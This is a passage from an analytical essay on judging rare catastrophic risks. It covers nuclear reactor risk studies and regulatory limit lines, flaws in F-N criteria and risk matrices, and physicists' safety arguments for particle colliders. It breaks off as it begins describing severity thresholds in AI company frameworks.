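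Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected the most likely melt to kill nobody. To find the rarer, deadlier outcomes, they ran 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population through a computer. The table below shows the chances for one plant, and its last column gives the slope a between one row and the next.

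| Early deaths | Chance per year | Slope from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1.0 |
| 3,300 (the largest result) | about 1 in a billion | 1.9 |

Between 10 and 100 deaths, frequency falls only about threefold while deaths rise tenfold, so within that range the bigger accidents account for more of the expected deaths. The curve becomes steep only near the highest death tolls. That part depends entirely on the model, because no commercial reactor of this type had yet melted its fuel, let alone killed a thousand people.

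The team then compared the risk from 100 such plants with other dangers in the United States. They estimated that a reactor accident would cause at least 1,000 early deaths once in a million years, as often as a meteorite would kill that many people. Hurricanes that deadly came every 25 years and earthquakes every 50. The AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics replied that poker odds, unlike the odds of a reactor accident, can be calculated exactly.

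The comparison also left out most of the possible deaths. The curves counted only people who would die soon after an accident, because the team had no figures for later deaths from other kinds of disaster. According to the table above, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would kill fewer than ten people early on. The team calculated that an accident of the same likelihood would also cause 170 extra cancers a year among some ten million exposed people, or about 5,000 over 30 years at that rate. The team pointed out that doctors would struggle to notice the increase, since 17,000 cancers a year would occur in that population anyway.

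Rasmussen's team made a factual claim about the risk and left "a broader segment of society" to judge whether that risk was acceptable. Readers of the executive summary often did not separate the claim from the judgement.

### The Lewis review

The team's error bounds allowed for probabilities up to five times higher or lower than its curves showed, and numbers of deaths up to four times higher or lower. Members of Congress doubted that the results were so certain, and the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to check. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the reviewers approved of event trees and fault trees but not of the precision that Rasmussen's team claimed. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were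 "greatly understated".

Their reasons included thin data on many components, some faulty statistics, and inadequate treatment of common-cause failures. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little as the study claimed. Other errors overstated the risk, because the team had often used cautious regulatory assumptions and gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident. Nobody could say which errors were larger. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the upper limit set by operating experience.

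Wider error bounds may sound harmless if the central estimate stays the same, but they raise the average. Assume that uncertainty about a frequency follows a lognormal curve, and that the true value has a 90% chance of lying within a factor k of the central estimate. The average is then

central estimate × exp[(ln k / 1.645)² / 2]

The average is 1.6 times the central estimate when k = 5 and about 17 times when k = 50. A plant whose risk appears to be a fifth of the limit could therefore exceed it simply because the analyst was overconfident.

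The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed with Lewis about the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that WASH-1400 was most likely quite pessimistic, and that if it was too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper that compares the predictions with operating experience, cites EPRI's view that the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly". Lewis said on the television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed with him.

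In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

### Limits in official use

Britain has a limit for hazardous industrial sites such as chemical plants. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE derived this limit from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames where ministers had decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE later estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit.

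The Dutch limit for hazardous plants allows accidents that kill 50 or more people no more than 4 times in 10 million years (0.001/50² per year). That is 500 times stricter than the British figure. Such a large difference between two rich neighbouring countries suggests that history and politics shaped the limits more than any common view of what people will tolerate.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels of risk for nuclear sites. A risk above the upper level is unacceptable, and inspectors stop asking for improvements when a credible estimate puts the risk below the lower one. The levels given below come from ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of a new edition. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), and a dose above about 1,000 mSv in a short time causes radiation sickness.

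| Outcome of accidents | Upper level, per year | Lower level, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone off the site receives 1 to 10 mSv | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Someone off the site receives 100 to 1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Someone off the site receives more than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| A particular person dies | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 100 or more people die, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

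The off-site dose limits fall tenfold for each tenfold rise in dose. This slope of 1 is less steep than that of Farmer's line. The words "or eventually" add later cancer deaths to the count, which changes the result considerably. If only early deaths counted, the plant in WASH-1400 would be exactly at the lower level for 100 deaths. With later cancers included, it would be at least ten times that level and possibly above the upper one.

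The last row also has no upper end, so the same limits apply to 100 deaths and 100,000. ONR covers the worst cases with a separate principle called practical elimination. An operator has to show that an accident sequence leading to a large or early release is physically impossible, or extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". To show that it is extremely unlikely, the operator must point to specific safety measures at several stages of the accident as well as a low calculated frequency.

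In the United States, NEI 18-04, an industry guide for advanced reactors, uses a curve of frequency against dose at the plant's boundary. The NRC endorsed the guide in 2020 as one acceptable basis for a licence application. The curve allows a dose of 25 rem (250 mSv) once in 10,000 years and 750 rem, which would kill most people, once in 2 million years. The second dose is 30 times larger and its permitted frequency is 200 times lower, so the slope is about 1.6, close to the one Farmer chose half a century earlier. The guide also limits the plant's total risk, so a developer cannot pass by splitting one accident into many rarer ones.

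### Why meeting the limit is not enough

A 1974 law requires British employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty regulators call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, even if the risk is already below the upper limit. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator*, a tolerable risk is acceptable only when the applicant clearly shows that doing more is not reasonably practicable. In Britain, therefore, an operator making the severity-rarity argument must show that each frequency is below its limit, then list the further measures it could take and explain why it has not taken them.

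Suppose a chemical plant is exactly at HSE's limit, with an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years. The expected loss is 50/5,000 = 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.3 deaths over 30 years. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001, so removing the hazard is worth about £300,000. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the company has to pay up to £3 million to remove the hazard.

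If the accident were a thousand times rarer, the company would have to spend only up to £3,000, which would hardly pay for an engineer to study the question. ALARP therefore requires little spending on very rare disasters if the company values deaths this way. If the estimated frequency is a thousand times too low, the budget will be too. HSE considers higher values appropriate for risks that people especially dislike. However, its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk, meaning risk that is low for each person but could kill many at once.

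ONR does not let an operator justify a dangerous period by its short duration alone, or rely on averaging the risk over a longer time. An old plant whose risk is above the upper level may keep running only if the operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term. Inspectors then expect a plan to reduce the risk. The numbers have no legal force, and ONR tells its inspectors to use them as an aid to judgement.

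### What the accident record shows

At Three Mile Island, a pump failed and a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from working. A relief valve then stuck open, although the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for over an hour, and the operators misread what was happening and shut down the main coolant pumps. Hardly any radiation reached the public.

The accident was good evidence for part of WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not acting on this finding. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with identifying weaknesses that led to the accident and says its credibility was restored.

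The absolute numbers were less well supported. Lewis and colleagues counted some 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. The chance of a core melt in that time was 1.5% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and 7% at five times that rate, the top of the stated error range.

Since then, the world's power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had two more major meltdown accidents, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, bringing the total to three. WASH-1400's rate implies about one accident in that time. Three is not shocking, since chance would produce three or more about 8% of the time if that rate were correct. The count is statistically compatible with a true rate from 0.6 to 9 times the predicted one. Chernobyl's reactor was also a Soviet design that WASH-1400 did not cover.

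Fukushima is harder to reconcile with the predictions. A tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies, and three reactors melted within days. If each had melted independently at 1 in 20,000 per year, all three would melt in the same year about once in eight trillion years. The accident also cost far more than predicted. The most expensive accident in WASH-1400 caused $14 billion of property damage, or about $60 billion in 2016 money, and had a one in a billion chance per plant per year. In 2016 Japan's government put compensation and clean-up outside the plant at about 13.5 trillion yen, more than $110 billion. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team modelled American sites and a single melting reactor. Even so, at WASH-1400's rate, the chance of even a $14 billion accident in the roughly 15,000 reactor-years the world had accumulated by 2011 was about 1 in 70,000.

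In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), the statisticians Spencer Wheatley and Didier Sornette and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool studied 175 accidents from the whole nuclear record, measuring severity by cost. Accidents per reactor became rarer from the 1970s onwards, and the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island. But the tail of the cost distribution became very heavy, with a slope of 0.5 to 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined.

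With that slope, accidents in each tenfold band of cost add about three times as much expected cost as those in the band below. The industry seems to have become much better at preventing ordinary accidents without improving as much on the costliest ones. A regulator who tracked only the number of accidents, or the cost of a typical one, would have seen steady progress up to 2011.

This is weaker evidence about deaths than about money. Costs depend on how many people a government evacuates and how thoroughly it cleans up, and Fukushima was very expensive without causing any early radiation deaths. Two accidents are also too few to establish how the tail continues. The cost may have a natural maximum, or the worst accidents may be even more extreme than the slope implies, as Wheatley and his colleagues suspect. They could not measure how much safety improvements since Fukushima have helped.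 Still, when severity is measured by cost, the record does not support the steep slope that the severity-rarity argument depends on.

### Limit lines can contradict themselves

Even with perfect data, an F-N limit can give odd results. Evans and Verlander (1997) showed in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such limits can be unreasonable and inconsistent.

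Suppose a plant is allowed at most 1/n accidents a year that kill n or more people. Plant A has one possible accident, which kills 100 people and happens an average of 0.011 times a year. The limit for 100 deaths is 0.01, so plant A fails. Plant B averages 0.09 accidents a year that kill 10 people, 0.009 that kill 100 and 0.001 that kill 1,000. That makes 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 or more people, 0.01 that kill 100 or more and 0.001 that kill 1,000 or more. These totals equal the limits, so plant B passes, even though it kills an average of 2.8 people a year compared with plant A's 1.1.

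The inconsistency appears when two systems are combined. In the earlier example, two systems that barely passed alone passed easily together, but two systems that each fail can also pass together. If one system kills 10 people 0.15 times a year and another kills 100 people 0.015 times a year, each is 50% over its limit. Judged as a single system, with a limit of 2/n accidents a year that kill n or more people, they have 0.165 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.2, and 0.015 with 100 or more, against a limit of 0.02. An operator could therefore make two unacceptable plants meet the limit by filing a joint safety case.

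As before, only the worst ratio of a curve to its limit counts:

v = the largest value of F(n)/C(n), over all n

Here C(n) is the limit. Evans and Høj explain that a consistent test must give v = 1 for a pair of systems whenever each has v = 1 alone. But if the two systems' worst ratios occur at different death tolls, those ratios do not sum, and v for the pair is below 1. Expected deaths always add, so minimising them avoids the contradiction.

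HSE admits that the method has drawbacks but calls it helpful "if used sensibly", given the lack of alternatives. It describes its limits as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. This is a fair defence of using a line to decide which plants deserve a closer look, but not of using one to choose between two designs, as plants A and B show.

A weakness of average harm is that calculating it requires the whole curve, including the part with the least data. If the curve's slope is 1 or less, the result depends on the assumed worst case. Checking one point on a limit line requires only a single frequency. It seems sensible to do both, and to worry if the results conflict.

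### Risk matrices can rank hazards backwards

Many organisations put each hazard in a square of a risk matrix instead of drawing a curve. In 2008 the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can produce rankings worse than chance when the more severe hazards are less frequent, as the argument for accepting catastrophic risk assumes they are.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate the proof. Measure severity and frequency on scales from 0 to 1, call anything above 0.5 high, and define risk as severity times frequency. The matrix rates a hazard as low if both are low and medium if only one is high. Now let frequency equal 0.75 minus severity:

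| Severity | Frequency | Actual risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

With these numbers, every hazard rated medium has a smaller actual risk than every hazard rated low. Spending the safety budget on the medium hazards would be worse than picking hazards at random.

Cox's other example is more practical, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats it. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard gives both leaks the top frequency rating but treats a one-ounce spill as negligible, so the first leak scores as medium risk and the second as high. Yet the first leak spills 52 pounds a week, five times as much as the second.

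Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on real data for 12 infections that blood transfusions could pass on in Canada. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (-0.81), as Cox's result requires. The matrix still did not reverse the order of any of the actual infections, though it grouped risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 in the same "low" category. The researchers found a reversal only after adding invented hazards that fitted the trend in the data. They conclude that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

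That conclusion is reasonable for blood infections, but 12 cases with severity scores assigned by judgement are an easy test. The matrix also had logarithmic scales, which suit hazards that differ by factors of a million. Cox's problem should be worst for hazards whose frequency falls about as fast as their severity rises, because their actual risks are nearly equal and their ratings depend mostly on where someone drew the boundaries between the squares.

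## Particle colliders: arguing that a global disaster is improbable enough

Unlike nuclear engineers, physicists who defend a particle collider have no accidents of varying severity to learn from, because the disasters that people imagined would all destroy the Earth. The collider has no autonomy, and nobody expects an attacker. The severity-rarity argument therefore reduces to the claim that this single outcome is improbable enough.

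In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that some people worried the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but also brought up "strangelets". He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press still asked about it.

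A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of nuclear matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged one would attract and absorb nuclei, and might grow until it consumed the planet. The third imagined disaster was vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three colleagues, including Jaffe and Busza, to examine all three disasters. The revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concludes that well-established physics firmly excludes them.

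### The cosmic-ray argument

No test run could show that a collider is safe enough, so physicists looked for tests that nature had already run. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that have struck planets and stars for billions of years, some of them with more energy than any accelerator can supply. The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that each collision has the same small chance p of starting a disaster.
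2. Nature has run N such collisions, which would have started N × p disasters on average.
3. Astronomers see no sign of any, so N × p is probably not much above 1, and p is not much above 1/N.
4. A collider that makes n collisions therefore has at most about an n/N chance of causing a disaster.

For vacuum decay, N is about 10^47, the number of comparable collisions whose effects could have reached the Earth by now. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the upper bound on the probability that it causes vacuum decay is 2 × 10^-36.

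The argument assumes that natural collisions resemble those in the collider, but this is less certain for strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving fast, and a strangelet in it would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop. In RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest and survive. The Moon may therefore still exist only because any strangelets produced there were moving too fast to survive.

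Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the number of lunar collisions by a million. The table shows the reduced numbers, where "gold" means all very heavy nuclei. Each bound is 2 × 10^11 divided by the number in the middle column.

| Collisions counted on the Moon | Number after the reduction | Bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older, weaker accelerator | 10^22 | 2 in 100 billion |
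| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10^17 | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^16 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^11 | 1, which excludes nothing |

Natural collisions that more closely resemble RHIC's are rarer, so they give a weaker bound. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and iron to behave much like gold. These reasons are good but theoretical, and the choice between the first and third rows changes the bound by a factor of 500,000.

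Three physicists with ties to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, looked instead at head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*). Any slow strangelets from these collisions would settle in interstellar gas, end up in new stars and blow them up. A typical galaxy would lose about 2.5 × 10^16 × p stars a year this way. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Even if strangelets caused half of them, p would have to be below 10^-19, which makes the risk from ten years of RHIC less than 2 in 100 million.

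This version works only if strangelets last the millions of years it takes a star to form. One that lived for a millionth of a second would decay harmlessly in space, but could stop inside the Earth and start growing. The lunar argument doesn't depend on a long lifetime, so a dangerous strangelet could escape both arguments only if it had an unusual range of speeds and a short enough lifetime. Jaffe and colleagues found such assumptions contrived, but conceded that in the worst case there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They based their conclusion mainly on theory.

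### Why the LHC review added dense stars

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was due to start in 2008 at much higher energies than earlier colliders. CERN asked five physicists, four from its own theory division, to update an earlier safety study. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculate that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, a billion times on the Sun and 10^31 times in the visible universe. By the n/N rule, the Earth's survival alone gives an upper bound on the probability of disaster of only about 1 in 100,000, and the survival of other bodies gives much stronger bounds.

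Black holes had become a more serious concern since 1999. Brookhaven's reviewers had calculated that gravity was far too weak for RHIC to make one. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal paper, describes how developments in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions on this point. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might make tiny black holes.

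Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, which follows from basic quantum theory but which no experiment had directly detected. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) asked what would happen if that expectation were wrong. A stable black hole would usually start with an electric charge. The Earth or the Sun would stop charged black holes made by cosmic rays. Since both have survived for billions of years, those black holes must be harmless.

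An electrically neutral black hole is harder to rule out. If a cosmic ray made one, it would pass through the Earth and the Sun, whereas the LHC could make one slow enough to stay in the Earth. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore no evidence of safety in this case. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes, so the physicists added them to the argument.

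Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a dense star. The result depends on the distance at which gravity switches from its extra-dimensional strength to its familiar one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to harm the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every possible distance.

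This argument still depends on cosmic rays getting through a star's magnetic field to its surface, and on estimates of what the rays consist of and how black holes slow down. Giddings and Mangano used pessimistic values for each. They concluded that there was no significant risk but did not state a probability.

Ellis and colleagues could draw on several years of RHIC results to assess the risk from strangelets. The collisions there behaved like a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees, in which a strangelet would be about as likely to form as an ice cube. Copper nuclei are close to iron in size, and their collisions followed the same pattern as those between gold nuclei, which supported the assumption behind the lunar argument. This evidence helped the safety case for the LHC, but it did not exist when Brookhaven decided to start RHIC.

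### Kent's count of expected deaths

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked whether the published bounds were low enough, even if they were correct. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplies each one by the world population of about 6 billion:

- The bound from exploding stars, 2 in 100 million, allows up to 120 expected deaths.
- The weakest usable lunar bound, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000.
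- The strongest lunar bound, 2 in 100 billion, allows about one-eighth of a death.

Kent argues that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. If society is at all averse to large disasters, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number of people. Under the bound from exploding stars, RHIC could cause up to 12 expected deaths a year, 1,200 times as many as a chemical plant at the British limit for societal risk.

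Kent also used a British rule for nuclear waste, which requires operators to keep looking for improvements until the yearly risk to the few people most exposed is below one in a million. If this is treated as a one-in-a-million chance of killing about five people, a disaster that killed everyone would need a probability of about 1 in 10^15 a year to give the same expected number of deaths. Counting the 10^17 people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to 1 in 10^22. These limits are more debatable than the figure of 120 deaths because they apply a rule meant for a handful of neighbours to all of humanity, and the second also depends on how much weight future people should have.

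In response, the physicist Álvaro De Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Jaffe and colleagues had said in the first version of their paper that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed such reassurances, wrote that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, and put more weight on the theoretical arguments. According to Kent, the US government had by then authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven apparently never sought approval again.

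Dar and colleagues wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But at their bound of 2 in a billion per year, a run of that length would produce one dangerous strangelet on average. They showed only that the Earth would probably not be destroyed early in the run.

Officials at CERN and Brookhaven also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway, but this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year. The bound from exploding stars would narrowly fail the test in any case, because it is twice the asteroid figure.

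A better defence is that the bounds are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent agrees that the risk is zero if current theory is right. The expected-deaths calculation therefore does not show that RHIC was dangerous, only that the astronomical evidence was not enough on its own and that the case for safety depended on how far people could trust the theory.

In a 2015 note to the paper, Kent adds that the lunar bounds are weaker than they look. They allow an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, and the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving at that rate. The bounds would have to be three times weaker to give 95% confidence, by the same rule of three that applies to aircraft tests.

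### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this question of trust into a formula. A safety argument is either sound or flawed, so a disaster must happen either when it is sound or when it is flawed. Adding the two possibilities gives

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". A safety report gives only P(disaster | sound), because no argument can fully account for the chance that it is wrong.

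Take an invented case. Physicists calculate a risk of 1 in a billion, their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. Then

P(disaster) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-4 × 10^-3 = about 1.01 × 10^-7

The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure, and 99% of it comes from the second term. If the physicists refined their calculation and got 1 in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 1%, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total.

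A very small published probability therefore means little without an estimate of the second term. Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to the legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If we used 10^-40 in the invented case, the total risk would still be 1 in 10 million.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is already almost zero, extra uncertainty is more likely to raise it than lower it, because nearly any other value is higher. The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. A 10% chance of a flaw hardly changes an estimated one in three chance of failure, but it can raise an estimate of one in a billion many times over.

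The formula also seems to count against harmless activities, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as risky, so the two risks cancel. Colliders are different because physicists have described possible mechanisms, however unlikely.

### Estimating the two terms

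Ord and colleagues start their estimate of P(flawed) with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of flaws is probably higher, because many serious errors never lead to a retraction. But the comparison is rough, because a collider review gets more attention than an average medical paper.

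They suggest separately estimating the chances that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model applies it properly, and that the calculations are correct. Dar and colleagues' argument has around 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a modelling or calculation error, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

The history of the collider arguments is probably a better guide. Physicists found that fast strangelets weaken the lunar argument, that short-lived ones weaken the argument from stars, and that extra dimensions might allow black holes. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom also pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. This objection does not affect the argument from distant white dwarfs, because people would still be around to see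 them explode.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom tried to fill this gap in the safety argument. They reasoned that if planets often met with disaster, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours. They used the Earth's late formation to derive an upper limit of 1 in a trillion per year on the risk from accelerators. Ord and colleagues accepted the correction, but Kent argued in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that it contains a fundamental error. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive for any given time as one that formed early, so the rate can't be inferred from when the planet formed.

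With this many gaps in a handful of arguments, a 1 in 1,000 chance that any one of them is flawed looks optimistic. But none of the gaps revealed a danger, because each disaster still required further unlikely physics, which suggests that P(disaster | flawed) is small. The two probabilities also depend on each other, because someone who counts every minor slip as a flaw should use a higher P(flawed) and a lower P(disaster | flawed).

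P(disaster | flawed) is the harder term to estimate. One approach is to list what else a disaster would require if the main argument failed. A strangelet disaster requires strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, their charge to be negative, and the collider to produce such a lump. If these conditions were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance (an invented figure), the chance of disaster would be 1 in 100 million. However, physicists cannot yet reliably calculate the properties of strange matter, and one surprise in the theory could make several of these conditions true at once.

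Ord and colleagues instead worked backwards from an acceptable loss. With a world population of 6.5 billion and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the second term, P(flawed) × P(disaster | flawed), must be below 1.5 in 10 million. If P(flawed) is 1 in 10,000, P(disaster | flawed) must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low value without a substantial argument, and concluded that the LHC review should not settle the question. That seems a fair reason to ask for more analysis, but it is not evidence that P(disaster | flawed) is above 0.15%, and the physics a disaster would require gives some reason to think it is far lower.

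### Whether independent arguments help

A second argument can greatly reduce the risk that flaws add. In the invented case, suppose physicists add another argument that would be sufficient alone and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail together one time in a million. If the chance of disaster when both fail is still 1 in 10,000, flaws add only 1 in 10 billion to the risk, a tenth of the calculated figure.

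As with aircraft parts, common causes reduce the benefit of a second argument. If one in twenty flaws in the first argument also ruins the second, perhaps because both use the same theory, flaws add 5 in a billion to the risk, 50 times as much as if they were independent. Kent raised this concern about RHIC, where the astronomical bounds relied on some of the same theoretical assumptions as the arguments they were meant to support.

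The safety argument for black holes at the LHC is better protected against error. Ord and colleagues describe it as three arguments in sequence: black holes evaporate, stable ones keep their charge and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and neutral ones would have destroyed dense stars. If the first argument fails, the second probably holds, because black holes would lose their charge through a process that relies on much the same principles as Hawking radiation, which would make them evaporate. The third argument depends mostly on how gravity behaves at distances much larger than the black hole, which physicists understand far better than its interior.

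Having different authors write each safety study can also reduce the chance of a shared mistake. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent called for a separate group to look for flaws in the case for safety. Ord and colleagues made a similar proposal. The two main LHC studies were less independent than this, since Mangano helped to write both and CERN employed most of the reviewers.

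### Igniting the atmosphere

Some of the scientists building the first atomic bomb in the 1940s had faced a similar question, whether it might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the air. The best documentary evidence is a 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller. They compared the energy released by fusing nitrogen nuclei with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. As quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they found that the losses always exceed the gains, so a self-sustaining reaction is unlikely at any temperature.

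They gave no probability of disaster. Kent notes that they left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and that they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the formula's terms, they admitted that P(flawed) was not zero but did not try to estimate it. Their report dates from a year after the first bomb test, so it does not prove what anyone had calculated beforehand.

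The well-known figure of three in a million comes from a later interview. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe were higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that threshold meant accepting some 7,000 expected deaths. Kent could find no calculation behind the figure. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, suggested through an intermediary in 2000 that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, which describes Teller raising the worry and Bethe helping to settle it, also draws on a later interview, from 1991.

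A later bomb test shows how such a calculation can fail. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo device to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It reached 15 million, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy.

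## AI company frameworks and laws: how severe is catastrophic, and how likely is too likely

When physicists published their bounds on the risk from colliders, no authority had decided how small a chance of destroying the Earth was acceptable. Leading AI companies, by contrast, publish rules in advance for judging when a model is too dangerous to release, partly because California and the European Union now expect it. The rules describe the worst outcomes, sometimes by the number of deaths and the dollar value of the damage, but neither the companies nor the lawmakers give a probability at which those outcomes become unacceptable.

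### Where each text draws the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high on purpose and deals with smaller harms elsewhere. It tracks models' ability to make biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and improve AI itself. A model reaches the "High" level when it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic training create a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" when it makes possible a new kind of danger, such as a novel germ that could kill millions.

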